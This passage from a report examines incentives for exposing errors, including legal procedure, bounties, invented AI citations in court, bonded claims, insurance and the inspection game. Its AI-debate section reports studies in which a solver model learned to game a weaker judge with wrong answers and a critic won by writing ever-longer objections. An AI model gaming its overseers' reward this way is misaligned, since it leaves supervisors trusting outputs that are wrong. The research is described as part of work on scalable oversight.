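Laboratory experiments have also compared the two procedures, including *Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Legal Procedure* (Dusek, Vyborna and colleagues, 1997). In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) focused on cases in which neither procedure had revealed the decisive facts, testing Shin's prediction that adversarial and inquisitorial judges would decide such cases differently. They also examined who gains and who loses under each procedure, which matters because a burden of proof can shift losses from one side to the other without reducing mistakes.

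### When a second side adds nothing

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, found that competition between parties can either increase or reduce the information they reveal. They also found that competing parties never reveal less than they would if they colluded, provided, roughly, that each can supply any missing information alone, whatever the others do.

This condition fails when each side holds a document that proves nothing without the other's. Suppose one company holds a list of coded patient numbers and another holds the test results for those codes. Neither gains anything by publishing alone, so both may stay silent, even if a single company holding both documents would have published them. A similar problem could arise if a developer held a model's training records and an outside tester had found failures that only those records could explain.

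*Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021) tested with real people how adding a second persuader affects what a receiver learns. With two persuaders, the receiver got more information in total and earned more. The first persuader also relied less on a device that blurred the message. Theory predicted that the two persuaders together would reveal everything, but they did not.

A judge can reach the wrong answer even when each side shows only true evidence. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) gives an example in which all the evidence averages 5. One advocate wants a high figure and shows only 9s, while the other wants a low one and shows only 4s. A judge who averages equal numbers of each gets 6.5.

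The true average is 5 only if there are four 4s for every 9, and giving both advocates equal space hides this ratio. If each advocate instead drew ten pieces of evidence at random and chose which to show, the first would have two 9s to show, on average, and the second would have eight 4s. The average of the evidence shown would again be 5. A panel judging complaints about a chatbot could apply the same idea by giving the developer and its critic random samples of conversations of the same size, instead of asking each for its ten best examples.

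*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) also models an adversarial court that relies on the most favourable evidence from each party, and a neutral investigator who takes the average of a sample. Neither system is always better, because the parties are better informed but the investigator is unbiased.

### Forged evidence

Unravelling fails if the seller of a $10,000 machine can forge a certificate saying it is worth $50,000. An opponent then has a reason to look for forgeries, as lawyers check the cases the other side cites. But an opponent without access to the inspector may be unable to prove that the certificate is forged.

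Evidence can still be informative when parties can falsify it, if doing so is costly enough. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, by Emons and Fluet, models parties who can distort evidence in their own favour at a cost. When the evidence strongly favours one party, only that party testifies, and when it is close to what the judge already expected, neither does. So in this model, a judge who hears from only one side shouldn't assume that the other was prevented from testifying.

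Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, argues that evidence nobody could fake is unlikely to be the best choice for a legal system. In this model, the law deters bad behaviour because favourable evidence is more expensive to produce for people who behave badly. For example, an honest company might get a letter from its bank for $100, while a dishonest one would have to pay a forger $50,000 and risk prison. A judge can therefore learn something from the letter even though it might be false. But Wirecard's auditor, EY, accepted confirmations from a trustee that apparently cost little to produce whether or not the money existed.

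### Bounties and listed companies

A bounty pays only the attacking side, which is enough when a single counterexample settles the question. If a developer claims that its model has no universal jailbreak, one working universal jailbreak refutes the claim, whatever evidence the defence finds. With the figures from the hospital example, a bounty hunter would need a reward of K/x, or $33,333, in such a case.

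Claims about how a model usually behaves need evidence from both sides. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice in 20 of 1,000 conversations, a bounty for bad advice might turn up all 20 and reveal nothing about the other 980. A judge needs to know about those 980 too to compare the chatbot with a human doctor. The developer will usually pay for that evidence without encouragement, because good results help sell the product.

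*Brave New Data* (2026) compares rewarding only one kind of evidence with rewarding both kinds equally. If only one kind earns a reward, searchers work harder the more they already expect to find it. Bounty hunters would therefore put most of their effort into models they distrust, and their silence about a model with a good reputation would be weak evidence that it is safe. Equal rewards can instead lead the searchers who are least sure of the answer to make the least effort.

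A short seller who attacks a listed company usually faces a better-funded defence. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that the adversarial system achieves any given level of justice at a lower social cost than the inquisitorial system. But they also found that it can be the worse choice in practice, because each side can spend only what it can afford, whereas the state controls all spending on investigation under the inquisitorial system.

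The prize formula shows how much this can matter. Let d be the chance that the company cancels out a critic's finding, for instance by hiring experts to write a reassuring report. The critic then needs a reward of

K / (x(1 − d))

If the two sides are evenly matched, d is 30% and the critic needs $47,619, as before. If the company can afford enough experts to raise d to 90%, the critic needs $333,333 for the same search. The company only has to keep investors undecided, not refute the finding, because undecided investors will leave the share price roughly where it was.

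A larger reward would help the critic, but a rule requiring the company to produce hard evidence would probably help more. A company that can pay for a reassuring report still can't produce a genuine bank statement for an account that doesn't exist.

### AI systems that argue before a weaker judge

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right. Researchers proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Studies usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer.

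The consultant in the early experiments was an advocate without an opponent, not a neutral investigator. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges did worse with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. These comparisons show the value of hearing a second side, but they don't show that debate beats honest advice.

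In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues found the same year that when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. The difference makes sense if debate helps mainly by revealing evidence the judge can't see, since a debater can quote the sentence that its opponent left out.

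Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Their consultant chose its own answer to a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for it. In the debates, a critic also read the answer and could agree or disagree. The researchers scored the judges on how well they recognised both right and wrong answers.

The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its objections. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The pairings where the critic helped also had the most capable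 models, so overall ability might explain part of the difference.

A single critique provided almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument had no measurable effect, so the method takes fewer resources than a full debate. The result also suggests that a developer should test whether a critic knows more than the judge before relying on the critic.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life. About half the participants started with a false belief about their subject. In the basic version, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The accuracy of people who heard from a single consultant fell from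 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks because people who read a debate started well below the 50% they could have got by guessing, while people who had a consultant started just above it. The percentages also imply that only about 92 people read a debate in the basic version, and a group that small could have reached the final accuracy of 57.6% by guessing.

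Combining several judges' answers helped more. When votes were weighted by each judge's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further. A panel that decides on bounties might therefore do better to vote separately than to discuss the case until everyone agrees.

Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. People can be poor judges too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports experiments in which most human judges sided with the debater whose case contained a bias.

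These experiments used debate to help a judge choose an answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model, which is closer to the theory of paid advocates. One copy of the model solved a mathematics problem and another criticised the solution. A weaker model, acting as judge, then voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The judge never saw the official answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

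Without a critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7% instead of 72.6%. A solver trained on the official answers reached 77.3%.

The researchers also trained the solver more slowly when it had a critic, which may have delayed it in learning to fool the judge. Slower training wouldn't explain the higher peak as easily.

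Critics can learn to fool the judge as well. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge preferred long answers. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but they acknowledge that a short limit can stop a critic from explaining a correct objection clearly.

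## Can errors in AI outputs be made profitable to expose?

Opposing lawyers are paid to attack each other's arguments, which since 2023 have sometimes cited court decisions that a chatbot invented. A lawyer who catches an opponent citing one can recover fees, and the court may throw out the opponent's case. Few other people earn anything by finding errors in AI writing, although academics have proposed several ways to pay them.

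### Invented cases in court

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up. The list had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that by October a public tracker, probably the same one, contained 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026.

Charlotin's database has columns for the court, the AI tool, the kind of error and the penalty, but not for who noticed the error. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, describes eight American cases in enough detail to show who noticed. Another party found the errors in six, and the court did in the other two. Barago, a litigator, picked these cases to persuade lawyers to check their opponents' work, so the cases may not be typical.

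Published decisions also omit some of the errors that opponents catch. In April 2026 the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner told its opponent, Sullivan & Cromwell, about false citations in an emergency motion. Sullivan & Cromwell itself reported the errors to the court and filed a corrected version. Other lawyers settle such problems before a hearing, which is one reason why the Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025) says the 520 cases it found in ten countries are probably a small fraction of the total.

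| Case | Who found the errors | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Williams v. Honl | The opponent | Just over $8,000 in fees for the opponent |
| Support Community v. MPH | The opponent | Fees for the opponent, and no replacements for the invented citations |
| Flycatcher v. Affable | A co-defendant's lawyer | Default judgment against Affable, and later $38,877.59 for the lawyer who reported the errors |
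| Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty | Two of the defendants | No fees for a third defendant, who raised the errors only after the court had |
| Noland v. Land of the Free | The court | A $10,000 fine, payable to the court, and nothing for the opponent |

The Flycatcher award came on 9 October 2026. The lawyer had asked for $43,086.59, or at most 75 hours of work at the approved rate of $575 an hour. The judge cut the fees by 10%, mainly because the lawyer who owed them practised alone and had little money. She reasoned that courts depend on lawyers to report their opponents' false citations. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) suggests that she may have created a financial incentive to police AI-generated filings.

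An award that covers only the lawyer's time is a weak incentive, because most checks find nothing. Suppose it costs $1,500 to check all the citations in a brief, and one brief in twenty contains an invented case. Writing up the finding costs another $6,000, and the court awards the full $7,500 spent on that brief. A company that has twenty briefs checked spends $36,000 and gets back $7,500.

Some courts award more. In a case about a fireworks show in Athens, Tennessee, a federal appeals court ordered two lawyers to pay their opponents' fees for the entire appeal, double costs and a fine of $15,000 each. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court did not expressly find that an AI had produced the false citations. The opponents would have had to pay most of those fees even if the brief had been honest, so they gained from the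 award. If the award in the example were $60,000, the company would come out $24,000 ahead.

For most clients, winning the case matters more than the fees. If discrediting the other side's brief raises the chance of winning a $500,000 case by ten percentage points, finding the error is worth $50,000. If the $1,500 check has a one in twenty chance of finding such an error, its expected value is $2,500, so it is worthwhile. In a $50,000 case, the expected value is only $250, so the check isn't worthwhile.

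The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, adds that many citations support minor points that nobody disputes, so a lawyer has little reason to look them up. Software can check citations in bulk, but someone still has to make sure that each apparent error isn't a typing mistake.

Judges have started to treat checking an opponent's citations as a duty. A Minneapolis court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not looked up his opponent's fictional citations, although it did not punish him. In a Californian dispute over a pet dog, one lawyer cited two invented cases in a letter. The opposing lawyer didn't notice and repeated them in a draft order, which the judge adopted. Her client appealed because the order relied on fake cases. The appeals court agreed that it did, but held that he had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had drafted the order, according to the ABA Journal's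 *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*.

Fee awards and duties both work badly against people without lawyers, who were responsible for 68 of the 87 Australian cases in the Centre's review. Someone who can't afford a lawyer probably can't pay for an opponent's either, and if neither side has one, the judge may be the only person able to check for errors.

Cheaper checking would therefore help more than larger awards. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested AI systems on legal-brief extracts, half of which they had altered to introduce errors, and on AI-written summaries of cases. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of its alarms were correct. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found 63%, and 76% of its alarms were correct. Most real briefs surely contain fewer errors than these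 extracts, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

Some false alarms happen because the free databases are incomplete. The test included 132 genuine citations that couldn't be found in CourtListener, a free database, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as invented. Clearing up such an alarm may require a commercial database, which can cost up to $100 a search.

### Deloitte's refund

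In July 2025 an Australian government department published a 237-page report on the welfare system, for which it had paid the consulting firm Deloitte A$440,000. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed more than a dozen fabrications attributed to his colleagues, according to Accounting Times. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Rudge alerted journalists, and Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee (Associated Press story in Newsday, 2025).

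In a revised version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used an AI model and maintained that the corrections did not affect the findings. The refund went to the government, and none of the coverage mentions a payment to Rudge. He could spot the errors easily because he knew the people whose work the report supposedly cited, but a report on another subject may have no such reader. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that a second Deloitte report, for a government in Canada, contained fabricated research.

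A government contract could hold back part of the price, say 10%, as a reward for the first person to prove that a source in the report was invented. For the Deloitte report, the reward would have been A$44,000. If checking the references took A$4,000 worth of time, a search would be worthwhile for anyone who saw more than a 9% chance of success. The contractor would also have a reason to check the references first, because it could lose the A$44,000. But the government would have to publish the report, and the reward would cover only invented sources, because bad analysis is much harder to prove.

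### Truth bounties

In *Truth Bounties*, Arbel and Gilbert (2024) propose that writers, politicians and publishers attach this kind of reward to their own statements. The speaker promises a sum, and anyone can claim it by proving to private arbitrators that the statement is false. Readers can see whether a statement has a bounty, whether anyone has challenged it and who won. In this report's terms, the statement is a bonded claim if the speaker deposits the money in advance.

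The bounty is supposed to separate honest speakers from liars by costing liars more. Suppose a speaker deposits $10,000 for a year, losing $500 in interest, and being believed is worth $3,000 to them. Someone challenges every statement, and the arbitrators wrongly reject 2% of true statements and correctly reject half of false ones.

| Speaker | Lost interest | Expected loss of the deposit | Value of being believed | Expected result |
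|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | −$500 | −$200 | +$3,000 | +$2,300 |
| Lying | −$500 | −$5,000 | +$3,000 | −$2,500 |

Only the honest speaker makes the deposit. But if the arbitrators rejected a quarter of the true statements, the honest speaker would only break even. And if the lie were worth $50,000, the liar would risk $10,000 to make it more convincing. It would take a deposit of about $100,000 to prevent that, and many honest speakers couldn't afford one that large.

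The economist Marshall Van Alstyne has proposed a similar guarantee, often called a truth warrant. Thinkers50's *The Price of Lies* describes a version for political advertising, in which a media platform sets a minimum "honest ad pledge". Politicians deposit at least that much and lose the deposit if the advertisement is false. One body defines what counts as a fake advertisement, and a separate one judges the cases. A politician who wants to look especially trustworthy can deposit two or three times the minimum.

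A lost pledge would give people a reason to look for lies if it went to whoever proved the advertisement false. If the platform or a charity kept it, the pledge would still punish liars, but nobody would earn anything by catching them.

The evidence that such guarantees work is thin. A commentary from AEI, an American think tank, calls the results on Van Alstyne's idea promising, but warns that people may find a guaranteed lie more believable until someone challenges it. That is a serious weakness if a lie only has to be believed until election day. Arbel and Gilbert set up a nonprofit called Pledged to put truth bounties into practice, according to the University of Virginia School of Law, and Cicero's *Truth Bounties* describes a student's prototype of a website for them. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Truth Markets and Their Discontents* says markets may be able to price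 truth, but doubts that there is enough demand for it.

AI developers may have customers who are more willing than newspaper readers to pay for a guarantee of accuracy. A reader who enjoys a false story about a rival party loses nothing by believing it, but a hospital choosing between two systems for summarising patient records would probably pay more for the one with a guarantee, since it would bear much of the cost of a mistake.

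### Bonded claims on a blockchain

UMA, a project that runs on blockchains, uses deposits to settle questions of fact. A blockchain is a shared record that no single company controls. Programs on it can move money automatically, but they can't see whether a football team won or a law passed. A service that supplies such facts is called an oracle, and UMA's works in four steps:

1. Someone asserts a fact and deposits money.
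2. A challenge window opens. If nobody objects before it closes, the oracle treats the assertion as true and the deposit goes back.
3. Anyone who objects must deposit the same amount.
4. People who own UMA's digital tokens vote on who is right, and a voter with more tokens has more votes. The loser's deposit pays the winner and may also cover a fee.

Most assertions never need a vote, which keeps the system cheap. The same system could handle simple claims about AI outputs. Suppose a company sells AI summaries of court judgments. It deposits $1,000 on the assertion that a certain judgment contains a certain sentence, and gives everyone three days to object. A law student spends $50 worth of time looking up the judgment, can't find the sentence, and deposits another $1,000 to dispute the claim, which sends it to a vote. In this example, the winner gets back their deposit plus half of the loser's,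 and the other half pays for the vote.

If p is the chance that the vote goes the student's way, the search and the challenge together are profitable when

p × $500 − (1 − p) × $1,000 > $50

So p must be above 70%. A missing sentence should be easy enough to prove. But if the company had asserted that its summary was "fair", the student might have only an even chance of persuading the voters, and would then lose $300 on average. Like the refundable deposit for bug reports, the matching deposit keeps out frivolous challenges but also deters people who have a reasonable suspicion and no proof.

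### Who decides?

The result of a vote by token holders depends on the honesty of the people who own most of the tokens. Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, has used UMA's oracle to settle bets, and a person can bet on a question and also vote on the answer.

Suppose a trader holds a bet that pays $5 million if the oracle's answer is yes, when the true answer is clearly no. Few token holders vote, so $8 million of tokens is enough to win. The trader buys them, votes yes, and sells them after the scandal has cut their price by 30%. The trader loses $2.4 million on the tokens but collects $5 million on the bet, a gain of $2.6 million minus the original cost of the bet. The challenger's $1,000 deposit doesn't change this. An attack is profitable whenever the money that depends on the answer exceeds the cost of controlling the vote.

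Fining people who vote with the minority, a common way to discourage careless votes, can make this worse. Small voters who see a large owner take a side will be tempted to follow, even if they know the answer is wrong.

Replacing the vote with a panel creates other problems. AEI's commentary points out that retired judges would be credible but expensive, and that many people distrust subject experts. People will also put pressure on arbiters whose decisions matter. A panel appointed by an AI developer has the same conflict of interest as the biology bounties. Instead, the developer and its customers could each name one member, and those two could choose a third, as often happens in commercial arbitration.

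The best protection is a question that leaves the resolver little to decide. Overcoming Bias' *News Accuracy Bonds* proposes covering only claims that someone can prove wrong to an expert, attentive and neutral judge. An invented court case would qualify, but an article that misleads by emphasis would not, and neither would much of what is wrong with AI-written text.

### Warranties and insurance

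An ordinary warranty relies less on outsiders to find errors. The seller promises to compensate the customer for certain errors, for example $5,000 for every case invented by a legal research tool that appears in a filed brief. The customer already has the brief and now has a reason to check it. But a dishonest customer could prompt the tool to invent a case and deliberately leave it in the brief. The seller could discourage this by covering only actual losses, such as a fee award to an opponent, but then the warranty would pay customers nothing for finding an error before the judge did.

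If the seller is a small start-up, it may be unable to keep its promise after a bad year, so an insurer could guarantee the promise. *The Price of Lies* proposes a similar arrangement for politicians with little money, who could have a fact-checker approve a message in advance and let investors guarantee the pledge.

An insurer has a financial reason to test an AI system before covering it. Suppose it insures 1,000 law firms against invented citations, each of which costs a firm $20,000. The insurer believes that one firm in 100 will have such a case in a year, so it expects $200,000 in claims and charges each firm $300. If the true rate is one in 50, claims come to $400,000 and the insurer loses $100,000. It would willingly pay $30,000 for a test that revealed the true rate.

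The insurer still differs from a short seller or a bounty hunter because it earns its premium whether or not it finds a fault. But unlike an auditor on a fixed fee, it automatically loses money if it is too trusting. It can limit those losses with exclusions and a cap on payments, but each of these reduces its need to know how good the system is.

The insurer also has little reason to publish what it learns. Before it sells the policies, its test results give it an advantage over other insurers. After it sells them, announcing a fault might prompt customers to search their old briefs and make claims. Outsiders would learn mainly from the price. If cover for one tool costs three times as much as cover for another, buyers can guess that the insurer expects more claims from the first.

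AI errors are also awkward to insure because many customers use the same model. House fires mostly happen independently, so an insurer with 1,000 houses can predict its costs fairly well. But a faulty update could raise the rate of invented citations at all 1,000 law firms at once. If one firm in ten then made a claim, the insurer would owe $2 million after collecting $300,000 in premiums. An insurer that feared this would want to test every update, or would refuse to cover the risk.

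### A fact, a medical answer and a forecast

How well each of these designs works depends on the kind of output. The costs in the table are rough assumptions, except the price of a database search.

| Output | Who can resolve it | How soon | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The judgment contains this sentence" | Anyone who can open the judgment | Within minutes | Up to about $100 for the search |
| "You don't need to see a doctor about this pain" | Doctors who have read the whole conversation | Days or weeks | $1,200 for three doctors, at $200 an hour for two hours each |
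| "There is a 70% chance that the bill will pass this year" | Anyone who can read the public record | At the end of the year | Almost nothing, but one result proves little |

The quotation suits a truth bounty or a bonded claim. Two strangers who open the same judgment will nearly always agree on whether the quotation is accurate, so the resolver has little power to abuse. Even a prize of a few hundred dollars could be enough if the challenger can look up the judgment for free.

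A $1,000 bounty wouldn't cover the cost of the panel of doctors needed to judge the medical answer. The doctors may disagree, and the patient's outcome doesn't settle whether the advice was good, because bad advice often does no harm and a patient can have a heart attack after good advice. A developer could make a narrower claim, such as that its chatbot never contradicts a named set of clinical guidelines. That claim would be much cheaper to judge, but it would miss harmful answers to questions the guidelines don't cover. Insurance probably fits medical answers better than a bounty, because an insurer can pay for actual injuries and spread the cost of doctors' opinions over thousands of policies.

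A single forecast that a bill has a 70% chance of passing can't be proved false, since the bill could fail even if the forecast was sound, but a record of many forecasts can be tested. If a system gives 70% to each of ten independent events, six or fewer will happen about 35% of the time even when its forecasts are right, while with 100 such events, 60 or fewer will happen only about 2% of the time. A developer could therefore deposit money on the accuracy of its next 100 forecasts, although a challenger might have to wait years for the result.

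Betting avoids most of that wait, and nobody has to rule that the forecast was wrong. The developer pays $70 and a critic pays $30, and whoever is right about the bill takes the $100. If the forecast is accurate, both expect to break even. A critic who knows the true chance is 50% expects to collect $50 on a $30 stake, a profit of $20. The bet still needs a resolver, but only to decide whether the bill passed, which is a much simpler question.

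### Answers that only one person sees

Courts can catch invented citations because lawyers file their briefs where an opponent will read them, and Rudge could catch Deloitte because the government put the report on its website. Most people who ask a chatbot about a rash or a tax form never show the answer to anyone. Outsiders can't challenge an answer they never see, however large the bounty. The user could challenge it, but someone who knew enough to spot the mistake might not have asked the question.

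A developer can still make a public claim about its chatbot's private answers as a group. Suppose it deposits $50,000 on the claim that the chatbot gives a wrong medicine dose in fewer than one answer in 1,000. A challenger asks 5,000 questions, drawn at random from a long list both sides have accepted. If the claim is true, the challenger will find 12 or more wrong doses less than 1% of the time, so the two sides could agree that the challenger wins the deposit by finding at least 12. If the true rate is three in 1,000, the challenger has about an 80% chance of finding that many.

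Checking 5,000 answers at $2 each costs $10,000, so the test is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the chance of winning is above 20%. Drawing the questions at random stops either side from picking ones that favor it.

Even a fair list may differ from what people really ask. Patients misspell drug names, leave out their other medicines and ask follow-up questions, and some chatbots adapt to what a user said weeks earlier. A random sample of real conversations would be a better test. The developer would need users' consent and would have to remove their names. Only the developer can draw that sample, so an outsider would have to check that nobody had removed the bad conversations first.

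## Who pays the checkers when errors become rare?

Testing the chatbot in the last example costs $10,000, so people will do it only while they think the developer's claim has a fair chance of being false. If the developer makes the chatbot much more accurate, challengers will stop testing it, even though it will still get some doses wrong. All adversarial rewards have this weakness, because checkers earn less as faults become rarer. People lie more once nobody is checking, which makes it worthwhile to check for lies again. But accidental errors don't increase just because the checkers have left, so somebody else may have to pay to find the last few.

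### When the errors are lies

Game theorists model the contest between liars and checkers as the inspection game. A claimant decides whether to lie and a checker decides whether to check, neither knowing the other's choice. Suppose a lie earns the claimant g = $1,000 if unchecked and costs the claimant F = $9,000 if checked. A check costs the checker c = $200 and always exposes a lie, which earns the checker a reward of R = $10,000.

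The only stable outcome is that some claimants lie and checkers examine some of the claims. If everybody lied, every check would be profitable, so checkers would check everything and lying would become foolish. Once claimants stopped lying, every check would waste $200, so checkers would stop and lying would become profitable again.

Let x be the share of claims that are lies. A check earns xR − c on average. More people check if this is positive and fewer if it is negative, so it settles at zero:

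x = c / R = 200 / 10,000 = 2%

Let y be the chance that somebody checks a claim. Lying earns (1 − y)g − yF on average, which also has to settle at zero:

y = g / (g + F) = 1,000 / 10,000 = 10%

| Change | Share of lies | Chance of a check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 10% |
| Reward doubled to $20,000 | 1% | 10% |
| Penalty raised to $19,000 | 2% | 5% |
| Cost of a check halved to $100 | 1% | 10% |
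| Bonded claim with a $20,000 deposit | 1% | 4.8% |

A larger reward reduces lying but not the rate of checking. Checking rises at first, and claimants respond by lying less, until the average reward from a check again equals its cost (1% of $20,000 is $200). So checkers make no profit on average, however large the reward. If c includes a normal wage, they can still make a living, but no better than in another job.

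A heavier penalty instead leaves the share of lies at 2% and halves the checking, because fewer checks are enough to make lying unprofitable. In a bonded claim where the challenger wins the whole deposit, the deposit is both penalty and reward, so a larger one reduces both lying and checking.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) disputes the idea that penalties don't affect lying. In its simulations, people copy others who are doing better instead of calculating the best strategy, and heavy penalties usually wiped out crime. But when there were very few inspectors per citizen, the size of the penalty didn't matter. In that case, if crime started out rarer than c/R, too rare for inspection to pay, it eventually took over completely.

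That result depends partly on the model's rule that people adopt a strategy only if they see somebody else using it. Under that rule, checking can't return once the last inspector has quit. Real checkers do come back. For example, activist short sellers ran more campaigns in 2025 than in 2024, after several years of decline.

In 1980, the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz made a related argument about share prices. If prices already reflected everything that research could discover, research would earn nothing and investors would stop paying for it. Prices would then stop reflecting what research could discover. So prices have to stay slightly wrong, by enough to repay investors for their research. Similarly, in the inspection game, the rewards for catching the remaining 2% of lies fund the checking.

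### When the errors are accidents

Most AI errors are accidents. A legal research tool doesn't invent more court cases because lawyers have stopped looking them up. Let e be the share of outputs that contain an error, and d the chance that a check finds it. Checking then pays only if

e × d × R > c

With the same cost and reward, and d = 50%, checking pays only if the error rate is above 4%. The table shows results for a system that produces 10,000 outputs, assuming that people check all of them if checking pays and none otherwise.

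| Error rate | Errors | Average reward per check | Does checking pay? | Errors nobody finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | $250 | Yes | 250 |
| 3% | 300 | $150 | No | 300 |
| 1% | 100 | $50 | No | 100 |

When the developer reduces the error rate from 5% to 3%, the number of errors that reach users rises from 250 to 300, because the checkers leave.

Checkers should sometimes leave when errors become rare. If an undetected error does $30,000 of harm, a check is worth $450 on average at an error rate of 3%, more than twice its $200 cost. At 1%, it is worth only $150, less than it costs. But if each error does $1 million of harm, checking is worthwhile until the error rate falls to 0.04%, and a $10,000 reward would stop attracting checkers long before that. To keep them for as long as they are useful, the reward would have to match the harm, and few developers would offer $1 million for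 one wrong answer.

### The verifier's dilemma

Blockchains have the same difficulty. On Ethereum, miners used to race to add the next block of transactions. The winner collected the fees, and the others were supposed to check the winner's block without pay. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) explains that checking took time, which put them behind in the next race. A miner who skipped the check could get ahead, but risked building on an invalid block. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) blames this dilemma for a split in the Bitcoin blockchain in July 2015 that temporarily disrupted the whole network.

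*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) proves that rewards can't eliminate cheating if checking costs something, honest work always passes, and checkers report only "success" or "fail". If nobody cheats, a checker does best by reporting success without looking, which makes cheating profitable. When cheating is rare enough, any reward with an upper limit is too small to cover the cost of checking. Fining lazy checkers can make cheating less common but, as in the inspection game, can't eliminate it.

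The dilemma also affects people who want proof that a contractor has trained an AI model. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) notes that earlier schemes guarded against dishonest contractors but assumed that checkers were honest. That assumption is bold because even an efficient check has to repeat part of the training, according to Zhao and colleagues.

### Planting errors to keep people looking

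Teutsch and Reitwießner argued that checkers paid for each check have no reason to check carefully, while paying only for errors found won't attract people who expect to find none. Truebit, their system for outsourcing calculations, therefore occasionally makes the person doing a calculation submit a wrong answer, and anyone who catches this "forced error" wins a jackpot. Checkers can't tell in advance which answers are wrong, so they have a reason to check them all.

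Truebit's designers planned a forced error about once in every 1,000 tasks. If a check costs $200, the jackpot must therefore be at least $200,000. A tax on every task funds the jackpot, and the designers estimated that it would have to be 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the calculation. A customer with a $10 calculation would pay another $50 to $500. They set the tax this high partly because people may dislike income that comes in rare, large sums.

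Planted errors don't make checking cheaper. In the earlier example with a 1% error rate, real errors earn a checker $50 per check, which is $150 too little. Planting errors in another 3% of the outputs would add 3% × 50% × $10,000 = $150. This costs as much as paying a fee of $150 per check, but nobody can earn the money without looking for errors.

Someone could submit a wrong answer on purpose and tip off a friend to claim the jackpot, as with bugs planted for a bounty. They could also challenge the answer themselves under another name. If they had deposited 10 units of Ethereum's currency and the checker's expected jackpot was 1,000, they would lose the deposit but come out 990 ahead. Truebit therefore requires deposits larger than the expected jackpot.

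*Bootstrapping a stable computation token* (2019) describes a later design that instead shares a reward among everyone who checks a task. The total reward halves with each additional checker, so a person who poses as two checkers earns half as much as one who doesn't.

### Does attention hold?

Checkers can miss rare errors even when paid to look. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people found a smaller share of the targets when 2% of the images contained one than when 50% did. So as e falls, d tends to fall too, and the expected reward shrinks faster than the error rate.

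Many airports plant false threats to counter this. Software projects an old X-ray image of a gun or bomb onto the scan of a passenger's bag, and tells the screener at once if they spot it. At many European airports, screeners who find too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they can return to work. Screeners earn a wage whether or not they spot a threat, so the planted images are meant to keep them alert and measure their performance.

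Some evidence suggests that planting works. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that airport screeners in a study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues were better at finding banned objects when the objects were common, and stayed better after they became rare again.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested planted targets with students who searched for a letter T or O among similar shapes. Each letter appeared in a tenth of the ordinary trials. Adding 50 planted targets to 150 ordinary trials raised the share of ordinary targets that students found from 68.0% to 75.6%, and false alarms didn't rise noticeably.

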